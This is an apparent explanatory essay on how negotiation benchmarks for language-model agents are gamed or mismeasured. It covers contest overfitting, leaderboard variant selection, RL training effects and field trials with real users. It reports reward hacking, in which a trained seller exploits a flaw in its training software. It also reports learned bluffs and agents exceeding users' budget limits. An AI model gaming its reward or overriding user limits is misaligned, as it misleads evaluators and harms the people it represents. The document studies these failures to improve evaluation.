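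In 2011, eight of 18 agents reached the final. Their designers then had two weeks to improve them using the full results and all the scenarios from the qualifying round. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) explains that the organisers replaced the scenarios before the final so that tuning to the old ones wouldn't help. Because the entrants had designed the scenarios, the rules also prohibited agents from recognising a scenario and using their designers' knowledge of the other side's preferences.

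Baarslag and colleagues then examined how the finalists would do against other sets of opponents. Some did well in the tournament only when they could exploit weaker agents, and not against the top agents or copies of themselves. The agents that adapted most did consistently well against different sets of opponents but didn't necessarily win.

*A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* describes a second experiment, with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios, in which every other agent outperformed DoNA, the 2014 runner-up. Because both the opponents and the scenarios changed, the result doesn't show which of them DoNA had depended on.

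A strong new entrant can also change the order of the others. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) presents an agent whose settings were chosen by an optimiser, and which beat every rival in a tournament modelled on ANAC. The researchers then reran the tournament without their agent, because its presence had affected the other agents' results. Any developer who adds a model to a cross-play benchmark could also rerun the benchmark without it.

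*Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) reports that by 2021 the organisers wanted agents that learned about their opponents from one negotiation to the next. The scenarios repeated, so an agent could save information about one and use it when that scenario came up against a different opponent. To prevent this, the organisers built an elaborate system that controlled when agents could read their saved data. Only eight teams entered, and only two of their agents learned between negotiations. The next year, the organisers generated a new random scenario for every negotiation and dropped most of the restrictions. Nineteen agents took part, and more than half learned.

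The learning agents clearly had better average scores. But when Renting analysed the choice of agent as a game, as in the equilibrium rankings of the previous section, a naive strategy that learned nothing ranked first. Renting concludes that ranking by average score isn't robust and that no clear alternative exists. He may be right that there is no clear alternative, since the two methods measure different things. An average shows which agent did best against the others submitted that year, while the equilibrium shows which agent people would still use if everyone could choose again.

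ANAC's standard games may have contributed to such results. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a finding that the classic games describe the parties' preferences too simply, which would make it easier for an unsophisticated strategy to do well.

### Hidden scenarios in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held in 2024 for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, separated practice from testing more carefully than most language-model contests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 teams that built agents around the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams could add memory, calculations and planning steps but couldn't change the model.

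The contest had five kinds of situation: fruit merchants haggling over prices, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, strikes, friends choosing a pub, and a reality show built on classic dilemmas. During development, teams could test their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then scored the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios with new characters and different times, places and numbers of players. Sometimes a single agent joined a group of unfamiliar agents, and sometimes copies of it formed the majority.

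Several participants reported that their agents scored markedly higher in development than in the final. Smith and colleagues say the teams may have overfitted their agents to details of the public scenarios. The held-out scenarios may also have been harder, as some included characters who had no intention of cooperating. To tell which explanation was right, the organisers could have run an untuned agent through both phases. If its score fell as far as everyone else's, the scenarios were harder, but if it fell much less, tuning was the likelier cause.

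The effect on the ranking is less clear than the effect on the scores. If every team loses the same number of points, the order doesn't change, and the participants reported on their own scores, not their places. The top three agents in the final were the same under every ranking method that Smith and colleagues tried, including Elo ratings and several voting rules. The choice of formula therefore probably didn't determine the winners, but this doesn't show whether the same teams had led on the public scenarios. Contest organizers could answer that by publishing the rankings from both the public scenarios and the final.

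Most of the tuning achieved little on the held-out scores. The average agent got about 43% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest, and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline, the "rational agent". A team looking only at its development score might have thought it had made much more progress.

### The best of many tries

A developer can move up the ranking without using an exploit or improving the agent, by testing many versions and publishing the best result. If ten versions are equally skilled and their scores differ only through luck, the best score will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true mean.

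You can check that this is about right. The best of ten scores falls below a given line only if all ten do. If luck is normally distributed, a single score has a 93.3% chance of falling below a line 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.933 to the tenth power is 0.50. So the best score is above that line half the time. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

In a negotiation benchmark, the relevant standard deviation is that of a variant's average score. If single negotiations have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points of surplus and each variant plays 100 of them, the averages have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The best of ten variants then looks 3.8 points better than it is, on average. That is more than the 3-point lead presented as meaningful in the earlier sample claim about models A and B. An equally skilled rival who tests only one agent has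 a 10 in 11 chance of finishing behind the best of the ten, because all 11 agents are equally likely to get the top score.

Usually the variants do differ, and testing them is then a sensible way to find a better one. Suppose that true skill varies by 2 points among the ten and luck still adds 2.5. The winning variant will score about 4.9 points above the average variant and will really be about 1.9 points better. The developer has made progress, but the published score overstates it by 3 points. (This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it needs no bad intentions.)

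The best-documented case comes from the chatbot leaderboard LMArena, then known as Chatbot Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of its head-to-head comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies could test many models privately, publish the best score and withhold the rest. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about 2 standard deviations too high by chance. Meta's variants surely differed in quality, so some of any gain was real. But there was no guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

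Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and began the study after noticing that its own model appeared in few comparisons. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, which they disclose. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a stated number of variants at a time, such as three.

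The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study in the spring of 2025. They defended leaving out scores for models that the public couldn't yet use, but agreed to revise how they choose which models to compare. But an announced policy is weak evidence of a change in practice. In December 2024, the operators had already committed to sampling models consistently, and Singh and colleagues still observed disparities after that. A buyer who relies on any leaderboard should look for the number of variants behind each score, and be suspicious of a narrow lead if the operators don't publish that number.

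This kind of selection is easy in negotiation benchmarks, where a new variant may be only a new prompt, but it is also easy to correct. A developer can try any number of variants if it names one before the scored games begin and those games are new. The luck that helped a variant win the trials then has no effect on its official score. The MIT contest worked this way. Participants could test many prompts in the sandbox but had to submit one for a fresh final. Each agent then played 392 games in each of the three final negotiations, and the order of the leading agents had settled after about 200.

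When a developer has published its best variant's score, an evaluator can rerun that variant and its closest rivals on a few hundred new games. The variant's lead should disappear if it came from picking the luckiest of ten equal variants, but a lead from an exploit like the one in Inject+Voss would remain unless the opponents changed too.

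## See what training on the benchmark teaches

Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model plays many negotiations, software scores each one, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is the model's own payoff, this resembles practice and may make the model a better negotiator. But the model often trains against a single partner that never changes, so it may only learn what makes that partner give in.

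### One training loop, step by step

In a paper of April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on their price game. The partner was always GPT-4.1. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Software picks an item, gives the buyer and the seller their private limits, and assigns the model one of the two roles.
2. The model negotiates with GPT-4.1 eight times over the same item, with the same limits. It chooses its words with some randomness, so the eight conversations differ.
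3. A formula scores each conversation.
4. The software works out how far each score lies above or below the average of the eight.
5. It adjusts the model so that the words it used in above-average conversations become more likely and those in below-average conversations less likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point.
6. The software picks a new item and starts again.

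The comparison in step 4 uses this formula:

advantage = (score − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Suppose the score is the model's share of the surplus. In six of eight conversations, the model bargains politely and gets 30%. In the other two, it happens to write "this is my final offer" early on, GPT-4.1 accepts, and the model gets 70%. The average is 40% and the standard deviation is 17.3 points, so each polite conversation has an advantage of −0.58 and each conversation with the bluff has an advantage of 1.73. After the update, the model will bluff more often.

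Training applies the same advantage to every word the model wrote in a conversation, so it also reinforces pleasantries that happened to accompany a good result. GPT-4.1 doesn't learn during training, so a bluff that works on it once will keep working, whereas a real supplier would eventually stop believing it. Training against a copy of the model that also learns removes the fixed opponent but can cause the problem seen in the equilibrium study, where the agent trained by self-play did best against itself.

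### Stubbornness that worked only on a machine

The problem is older than today's language models. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which people divided books, hats and balls. Each player had secret values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and scored zero if the negotiation failed. The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations. They then trained a copy of it to maximise its own score in negotiations with the original, which they left unchanged. They also tried planning, in which an agent simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible message and picks the message with the highest expected score.

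The table gives average points, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitator | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reward training raised scores by 1.7 points against the imitator and lowered them by 0.4 against people. The 0.4 drop could be luck, but there is no sign of the 1.7-point gain in the games against people. The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is exactly zero, although four agents are too few to conclude much from that.

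Lewis and colleagues concluded that reward training improved results with people too. The average for completed deals rose from 6.2 to 6.4, but there was no improvement when failed negotiations were included.

The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The imitator often gave in, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agents also learned to begin a message with "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this exploited a pattern in the human conversations, where messages that began this way usually came at the end and few people bargained further. Another learned tactic, pretending to want a worthless item and later conceding it, might work on people as well as machines.

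The researchers kept the partner fixed because, when both agents learned, their messages drifted away from human language. To limit the drift, they also added an update on the human conversations after every four updates on the payoff. The fixed partner helped keep the language intelligible, but it also meant the agent could learn that partner's weaknesses.

### When training brings no lasting gain

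Bergemann and colleagues trained their Qwen3 models in two stages, first to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1 and then with the reinforcement learning described above. They tested each version on products that weren't in its training data, against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, an opponent it had never faced.

The table shows the percentage of the available surplus that each model obtained before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Each percentage is the published deal rate multiplied by the published share of surplus, so failed talks count as zero.

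| Model and role | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 16 → 35 → 14 | 7 → 29 → 8 |
| 8B seller | 26 → 43 → 25 | 17 → 37 → 18 |
| 14B buyer | 23 → 32 → 21 | 12 → 24 → 12 |
| 14B seller | 38 → 29 → 40 | 31 → 25 → 36 |

Imitation helped in three of the four rows, by about the same amount against both opponents. The examples came from DeepSeek-R1, so both opponents were unfamiliar at that stage, and this is good evidence of a real gain in haggling skill. The exception is the 14B seller, which became so selective that it closed only 49% of possible deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97%.

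Reinforcement learning then undid nearly everything. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gives the same zero for payoff whether an agent sensibly walks away or accepts a losing deal, so closing a deal can only help. That explanation fits the 14B seller, which went back to closing 99% of possible deals. It doesn't fit the 8B buyer, whose deal rate fell from 86% to 70%. The buyer's share of the surplus in closed deals also fell, from 41% to 20%, so training lowered the payoff it was supposed to raise.

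One reason may be that payoff accounts for only 1 of the 2.5 points in the reward. The rest is for writing valid commands and making consistent offers. Another guess is that reinforcement learning didn't start from the imitation-trained models. The final models closely resemble the untrained ones, and according to the paper's appendix, the models spent the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning mastering valid commands, which imitation should already have taught them. A rerun could settle this.

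The games with no possible deal show the same reversal. Before training, the 8B seller sold at a loss in 4% of them. Imitation cut this to 0.5% or less, but after reinforcement learning it rose to 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini.

GPT-4.1 had a weakness that the Qwen buyers could have learned to exploit in training. The paper also reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, apparently the one that Yale announced. OpenAI's o3 came first as both buyer and seller. When o3 was buying and no good deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 11.5% of games. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen buyers never got GPT-4.1 to do this. We therefore can't learn from this stage of training whether gains transfer, because it produced hardly any.

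### A gain that carried over to a stronger seller

Reinforcement learning worked much better in another study from April 2026. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer against an untrained copy of the same model. They used 802 Amazon products for training and 128 others for testing. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus. It received zero for no deal and a negative score for making a deal when no good one was possible. Offering more than its budget or breaking the format ended the game with a score of −1.

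The buyer's average reward rose from 0.013 to 0.766 against the training seller, and from −0.274 to 0.408 against GPT-5.4, a much stronger seller it had not encountered before. As a buyer, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.402 and 0.182 in the same two tests.

The gains of 0.75 at home and 0.68 against GPT-5.4 both came partly from no longer breaking rules. Judging from the published deal rates and shares, avoiding penalties accounts for about 0.16 of the gain at home and 0.3 of the gain against GPT-5.4. Better deals account for roughly 0.6 at home and just under 0.4 against GPT-5.4. So a large part of the bargaining gain, about two thirds, carried over to GPT-5.4.

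The buyer also did better than GPT-5.4 against sellers instructed to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost everything. Against the last group, its reward was 0.117, while GPT-5.4's was about zero.

The trained buyer opened very low and then claimed to have reached its limit. With a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said it could go no higher. Liu and colleagues say that sophisticated persuasion emerged in the later stages of training, but the low opening and the bluff might have worked just as well with hardly any persuasive language. A rerun in which the buyer could send only prices would show whether the words mattered.

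*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports the same habit in small models. After training, they gave less away, and the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3% in a price game. If most language models yield to such phrases, a bluff learned on one will also work on others, but it may not work on people. Success against GPT-5.4 therefore rules out a trick that works only on Qwen, but not one that works only on language models.

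### A gain that depended on the buyer

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Fin AI Research, October 2026), Tabacof and Joglekar found both kinds of gain in one experiment. They trained sellers built on Google's Gemma 4, in four sizes from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. The training buyers were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The test buyers were a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each seller played 1,152 test negotiations, scored from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's ideal contract.

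With the standard learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, the gains rose from 0.001 for the smallest seller to 0.078 for the largest. Retraining the smallest seller at triple the standard rate produced a gain of 0.037, and retraining it at ten times the rate produced 0.050. A ranking by average score would therefore put the tenfold version first among the versions of the smallest seller.

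But almost all of its gain came from one buyer. The published figures imply an improvement of about 0.10 to 0.12 against GPT-5.6-Terra and essentially none against Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI developed both Terra and the training buyers, so the seller had probably learned habits that OpenAI's models share. But the test included only one buyer from each developer, so the difference could instead come from something peculiar to Terra or Sonnet.

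The tenfold version had also learned to exploit a flaw in the training software. If a seller accepted an offer and added new terms, the software closed the deal on those terms, even though the buyer had never offered them. In the tests, 56% of this seller's acceptances contained such terms, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers. The test software ignored the added terms, so they didn't help the seller there, but a benchmark with the same flaw as the training software would have rewarded them.

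Its writing also got worse. Fragments of code meant for the software appeared in 92% of its messages to buyers, and 53% of its messages began with "I appreciate".

The other sellers show that the same reward can teach different skills. At the standard rate, about 90% of the two largest sellers' gains came out of the buyer's share, so they had mainly learned to claim value. At the tripled rate, only about half of their gains did, and the two sides' combined value also rose.

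Evidence of transfer to new games is weaker. Tabacof and Joglekar kept one kind of contract, a used-car sale, out of training. Only two of the eight trained sellers clearly improved on it, but 128 negotiations per seller were too few to detect small gains.

### Trained in one market, tested in nine

Oh and colleagues varied the games more widely. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine markets and scores buyers with MERIT, the formula described earlier that combines surplus, price reduction and product match. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to imitate buyers in negotiations that people had preferred, so there was no reward to exploit. All the examples came from a market where either side could lie and the buyer chose among several products. They then tested the model in all nine markets against an unfamiliar seller, DeepSeek-v3.2.

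The average score rose from 0.986 to 1.459 in markets with several products, but only from 1.325 to 1.332 in markets with one product. The training therefore carried over to a new seller, but apparently only in markets similar to the one used for training.

Most of the improvement also came from closing more deals. In the markets with several products, the deal rate rose from 65% to 93%, while the score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57. Closing more deals is a real improvement for a buyer that had been missing good ones. But a buyer that had only become more agreeable would also score higher, because MERIT gives credit for product match.

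Oh and colleagues also improved buyers without training by putting MERIT's formula and feedback in the prompt. Across six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75 with one product and from 1.54 to 1.79 with several. A buyer that knows the formula should score higher on it, so other measures are more convincing. The researchers report that deal prices and profits were consistent with the improvement, and a separate language model usually preferred the new negotiations.

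### Four questions for any trained negotiator

A claim that training improved an agent's negotiation skill is stronger if the agent has been tested on different games, against unfamiliar opponents, in cases where no deal is possible, and on general abilities such as following instructions.

| Study | Held-out games | Unfamiliar opponents | No possible deal | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
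| Lewis and colleagues | Same game, new values | People | No | No |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Same game, new products | o3-mini | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Same game, new products | GPT-5.4, hostile sellers | Tracked in training | No |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Car sale, same structure | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Terra | No | No |
| Oh and colleagues | Eight other markets | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Not reported | No |

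None of these studies trained an agent on price haggling and tested it on contracts, or the reverse, so the evidence for transfer is mostly about new opponents and new products. The empty last column matters because a company that buys a trained agent also needs it to write clearly and follow instructions. In the contracts Tabacof and Joglekar used, any deal scored higher than no deal, so their sellers had no reason to learn when to walk away.

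### A before-and-after test

To find out what a model learned, an evaluator compares its versions from before and after training. Both play the training game with the training partner, then different games with partners neither has played with. The instructions, harness and mix of roles stay the same.

Suppose two models, A and B, both start with 40% of the available surplus in each setting.

| Model | At home, before → after | Gain at home | Elsewhere, before → after | Gain elsewhere |
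|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 60 | 20 | 40 → 43 | 3 |
| B | 40 → 52 | 12 | 40 → 50 | 10 |

A leads B by 8 points on the benchmark, but B leads by 7 everywhere else. If the gain elsewhere measures skill, 3 of A's 20 points come from skill and 17 from a narrow strategy, as Goodhart's law would lead us to expect, while 10 of B's 12 points come from skill and 2 from a narrow strategy.

Measuring these differences reliably takes many games. If scores in single negotiations have a standard deviation of 25 points and each of a model's four averages rests on 400 games, each gain has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between a model's two gains has a standard error of 2.5. A's 17-point difference is far too large to be luck, but B's 2-point difference could easily be luck, and A's 3-point gain elsewhere might be too.

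A small gain elsewhere may occur because the other opponents are so tough that no model can gain much against them. To check, the evaluator can train another copy directly on the other games and opponents. If that copy gains only 4 points there, A's 3 points are most of the available gain, but if it gains 15, A learned little that carries over.

Changing the game and the partner separately shows what A's strategy depends on. If A gains 18 points in a new game with its old partner but only 4 in the old game with a new partner, it has learned the partner's habits. The opposite pattern would suggest that A has learned something specific to the game, perhaps a flaw in its scoring.

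Even a large gain elsewhere can overstate how much a model's bargaining has improved. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained gained partly because it stopped breaking the rules, which helps against any opponent. An evaluator can measure this effect by training another copy that is rewarded only for making valid offers within its limit. If that copy gains 8 points both at home and elsewhere, most of B's 10-point gain elsewhere probably came from following the rules.

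## Compare the ranking with human opponents and real trades

An agent can do well in new games against new opponents and still disappoint the company that uses it, because its counterparts may be people and it won't be given a table of points. Psychologists say a test has predictive validity if its scores predict later results in the situation the test is for, such as job performance. A negotiation ranking has predictive validity if higher-ranked models also get better results in real trades.

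### What the comparison needs

The same models must be tested on the benchmark and against human opponents or in real trades, with the same instructions and harness if possible. Two models are too few, because their order would match by chance half the time. Even with ten models, a correlation of 0.7 between the two sets of results would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.92.

Each model also has to make enough trades. Suppose the prices a company pays for similar goods have a standard deviation of 10%, and one model pays 2% less than another on average. The company needs about 400 purchases by each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 4,000 purchases in total to compare ten models.

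The company should assign models to purchases at random. If it gives its best model the most important suppliers, the results will partly reflect differences between suppliers. It should also measure bargaining separately from other work. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office, the model had to maintain the inventory, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, so the shop's profit would be a poor measure of how well the model haggled.

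Finally, the outcome has to matter to the people the agent represents. A low price isn't a success if the goods are wrong or the supplier stops delivering. Evaluators should ask those people directly, because in the MIT contest the answers an AI agent gave on people's behalf matched their own answers only moderately.

### People and machines in the same game

People may respond to an offer differently from a language model, as Lewis and colleagues found when their stubborn agents met human partners. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models in a game of trading coloured chips. They recruited 216 people online, put them in groups of three and paid them a fixed fee plus whatever they gained from trading.

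Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players took turns proposing a swap, which the other two could accept or reject, until each had made three proposals. They couldn't send messages, so the game tested their choice of offers but not persuasion.

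The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, and with a program they called a Bayesian agent. It assigns a probability to every combination of values the other players might have and rules out combinations based on which offers they accept. It proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off, and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across the three versions of the game, the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80% and Gemini 42% to 45%.

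The similar totals for people and GPT-4o came from different behaviour. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused. GPT-4o tended to offer more than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and its copies usually accepted. Like any joint surplus, the total doesn't show how much a player gives up by making such generous offers.

Every group contained only one kind of player, so no person faced a machine. An agent that gives too much to its own copies gets some of it back when they are equally generous, but it might get nothing back from people. The Bayesian agent's lead may not hold against people either, because the agent assumes that others will accept any swap that benefits them. This is true of its copies, but people may refuse a swap they consider unfair. Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect the agent's behaviour to work in real negotiations.

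Testing mixed groups, such as one agent and two people, would settle both points. PieArena had business students negotiate against a model, but they faced only GPT-5, so the sessions couldn't show whether models would rank in the same order against people.

### Real products and simulated shoppers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from PieArena's, moved closer to real trade by using actual products. The team collected retail prices for 100 electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. Nine models then haggled over 50 of the products, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

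The buyer and the seller both saw the retail price. The buyer also had a budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could suit both sides.

OpenAI's o3 was best at moving the price in its favour as both buyer and seller. But as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned the highest total profits.

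Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports estimates of what a weak agent costs its user. DeepSeek-R1 served as the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agent was as capable as the seller's, which would be $600 on a $30,000 car. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. These estimates come from 39 cases in which every pairing of models reached a deal, so they leave out the cost of failed talks.

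Some agents also broke the limits they were given. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that retails for about $1,000, and whose agent agreed to pay $900. A score based on discounts would credit that agent with 10% off. Other agents sold below cost or paid more than the retail price, which was in their instructions.

Larger budgets also made buyers' agents bargain worse. They settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. A user might therefore save money by giving the agent a limit below the true one, at the risk of losing some good deals. A benchmark with one fixed limit per game wouldn't show how the budget affects bargaining.

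The study shows how models handle realistic prices. It can't show whether they buy what a person wants, because the experiments had no real shoppers and nobody received a phone or a car.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees let agents trade their real possessions in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person had a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the office's messaging system without human intervention.

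The company ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods.

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

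| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Opus got better prices as well as more deals, which suggests that it wasn't just more agreeable. The average item sold for about $20, so the price effects are around 12% to 13%. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

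In the simulated shopping study, the choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer, but this doesn't seem to hold in Project Deal. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Someone relying on those results might have used a cheap model for buying, but in Project Deal the better model was worth nearly as much to buyers as to sellers. The difference could be because the two studies used different models, or because second-hand goods have no retail price that both sides can look at.

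Every agent in the real market was Opus, so the comparison between Opus and Haiku depends on the mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out. However, the participants didn't know which market was real, and the agents were working from real people's wishes.

It is harder to say whether people cared about the difference. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the bundles of goods they would have ended up with, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, which may be right, but the sample is small. If 61% of all users preferred the Opus result, the same share as in this sample, a survey of 28 people would find a statistically significant preference only about one time in six.

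### Finding out what the person wants

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent may have negotiated a fair price, and the board certainly matched his taste, but the agent lacked information about what he owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understood the people they traded for. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then tried to trade these books for ones their users would like more. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check the agent's picture of that person's taste.

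An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of the 45 pairs, or about 27. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it probably is, but random guessing would get 22 or 23 pairs right.

The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about their users. A rough calculation shows how much that can matter. If a person's true liking for books and the agent's estimate of it are both normally distributed, agreement on 61% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Suppose the agent trades well enough to get any of ten books and picks the one it believes is best.

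expected gain = correlation × expected lead of the best of ten = 0.34 × 1.54 = 0.52

The gain is in standard deviations of the person's liking, relative to a random book. An agent that knew the person's taste perfectly would gain 1.54, three times as much. If that agent traded so badly that it always got the third-best book, it would still gain 0.66, more than the perfect trader.

Most negotiation benchmarks give each agent its payoffs, so they don't test whether it can find them out. An agent that represents a person has to do this first, by asking good questions and noticing what the answers leave open. A model that is good at haggling may not be good at this.

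To test how well an agent learns what its user wants, an evaluator can have people write down their preferences, let the agent interview them, and score its deals against what they wrote. Each agent should also play the same games with the written preferences in its prompt. Suppose model A earns 60 points for its user with the full preferences and 40 after an interview, while model B earns 55 and 48. An ordinary benchmark would rank A first, but a user who won't fill in a table of points should choose B.

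The omission matters less to a company buying a standard part, because it can state its requirements and its maximum price exactly. It matters more in a contract with ten terms, because a purchasing manager may never have decided how many dollars it is worth to get delivery a week sooner.

### The model and its instructions

A company usually writes its own instructions for an agent. If those instructions have a larger effect than the choice of model, a ranking of models won't help the company much.

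In Project Deal, some participants asked for friendly bargaining and others for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive bargaining had no significant effect on sale prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may own or want different things. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. The data are therefore consistent with aggressive instructions saving buyers as much as the $2.45 they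 saved by having Opus.

Project Swap provides stronger evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Results from the chip-trading game are consistent with this, since a more elaborate prompt, which had the model generate several offers and choose among them, didn't substantially improve either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

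How far this generalises depends on the models and instructions being compared. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the top and bottom of one company's range, so a large difference between them is unsurprising. Two leading models may be so close that a better prompt matters more than the difference between them. In the MIT contest, every agent ran on the same model, so prompts alone accounted for the difference between the winner and the agents at the bottom. Anthropic notes some tension between its finding and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

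### The missing correlation

Qian and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Project Deal each supply part of the comparison, but none of them correlates a published negotiation ranking with results in the field. Project Deal comes closest because it had real users, real goods and random assignment, but it had only two models, which is too few to test a ranking.

Existing tables don't show whether a benchmark's ranking holds in real trades. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the weaker models in PieArena's price game, but it did better than Haiku 4.5 in Project Deal, which consisted mostly of haggling over prices. These results are compatible, because Haiku wasn't among PieArena's 13 models and might have ranked even lower than Opus. Project Deal also required Opus to find trading partners and choose what to buy, which PieArena doesn't test.

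A market like Project Swap's could provide the missing test at modest cost. The organisers would randomly assign six or more models from a published ranking to participants and re-run the market many times, until every model had represented every participant. They would score each result by the participant's own ranking of the goods, then compare the resulting order of the models with the published ranking. After the agents have finished, the organisers should pick one of the mixed markets at random and carry out its trades, so that people have a reason to state their preferences carefully. Some of the traders should be people bargaining for themselves.
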